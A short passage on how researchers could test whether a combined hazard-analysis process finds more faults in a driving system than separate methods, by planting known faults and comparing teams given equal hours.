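Researchers have not yet settled whether a combined process finds more dangers than separate ones, but they could test it. They could plant known faults in a driving system, give some teams the combined process and others their usual methods, and allow both the same number of hours. If the teams using the combined process found no more faults than the others, the result would support critics who say it only adds paperwork.
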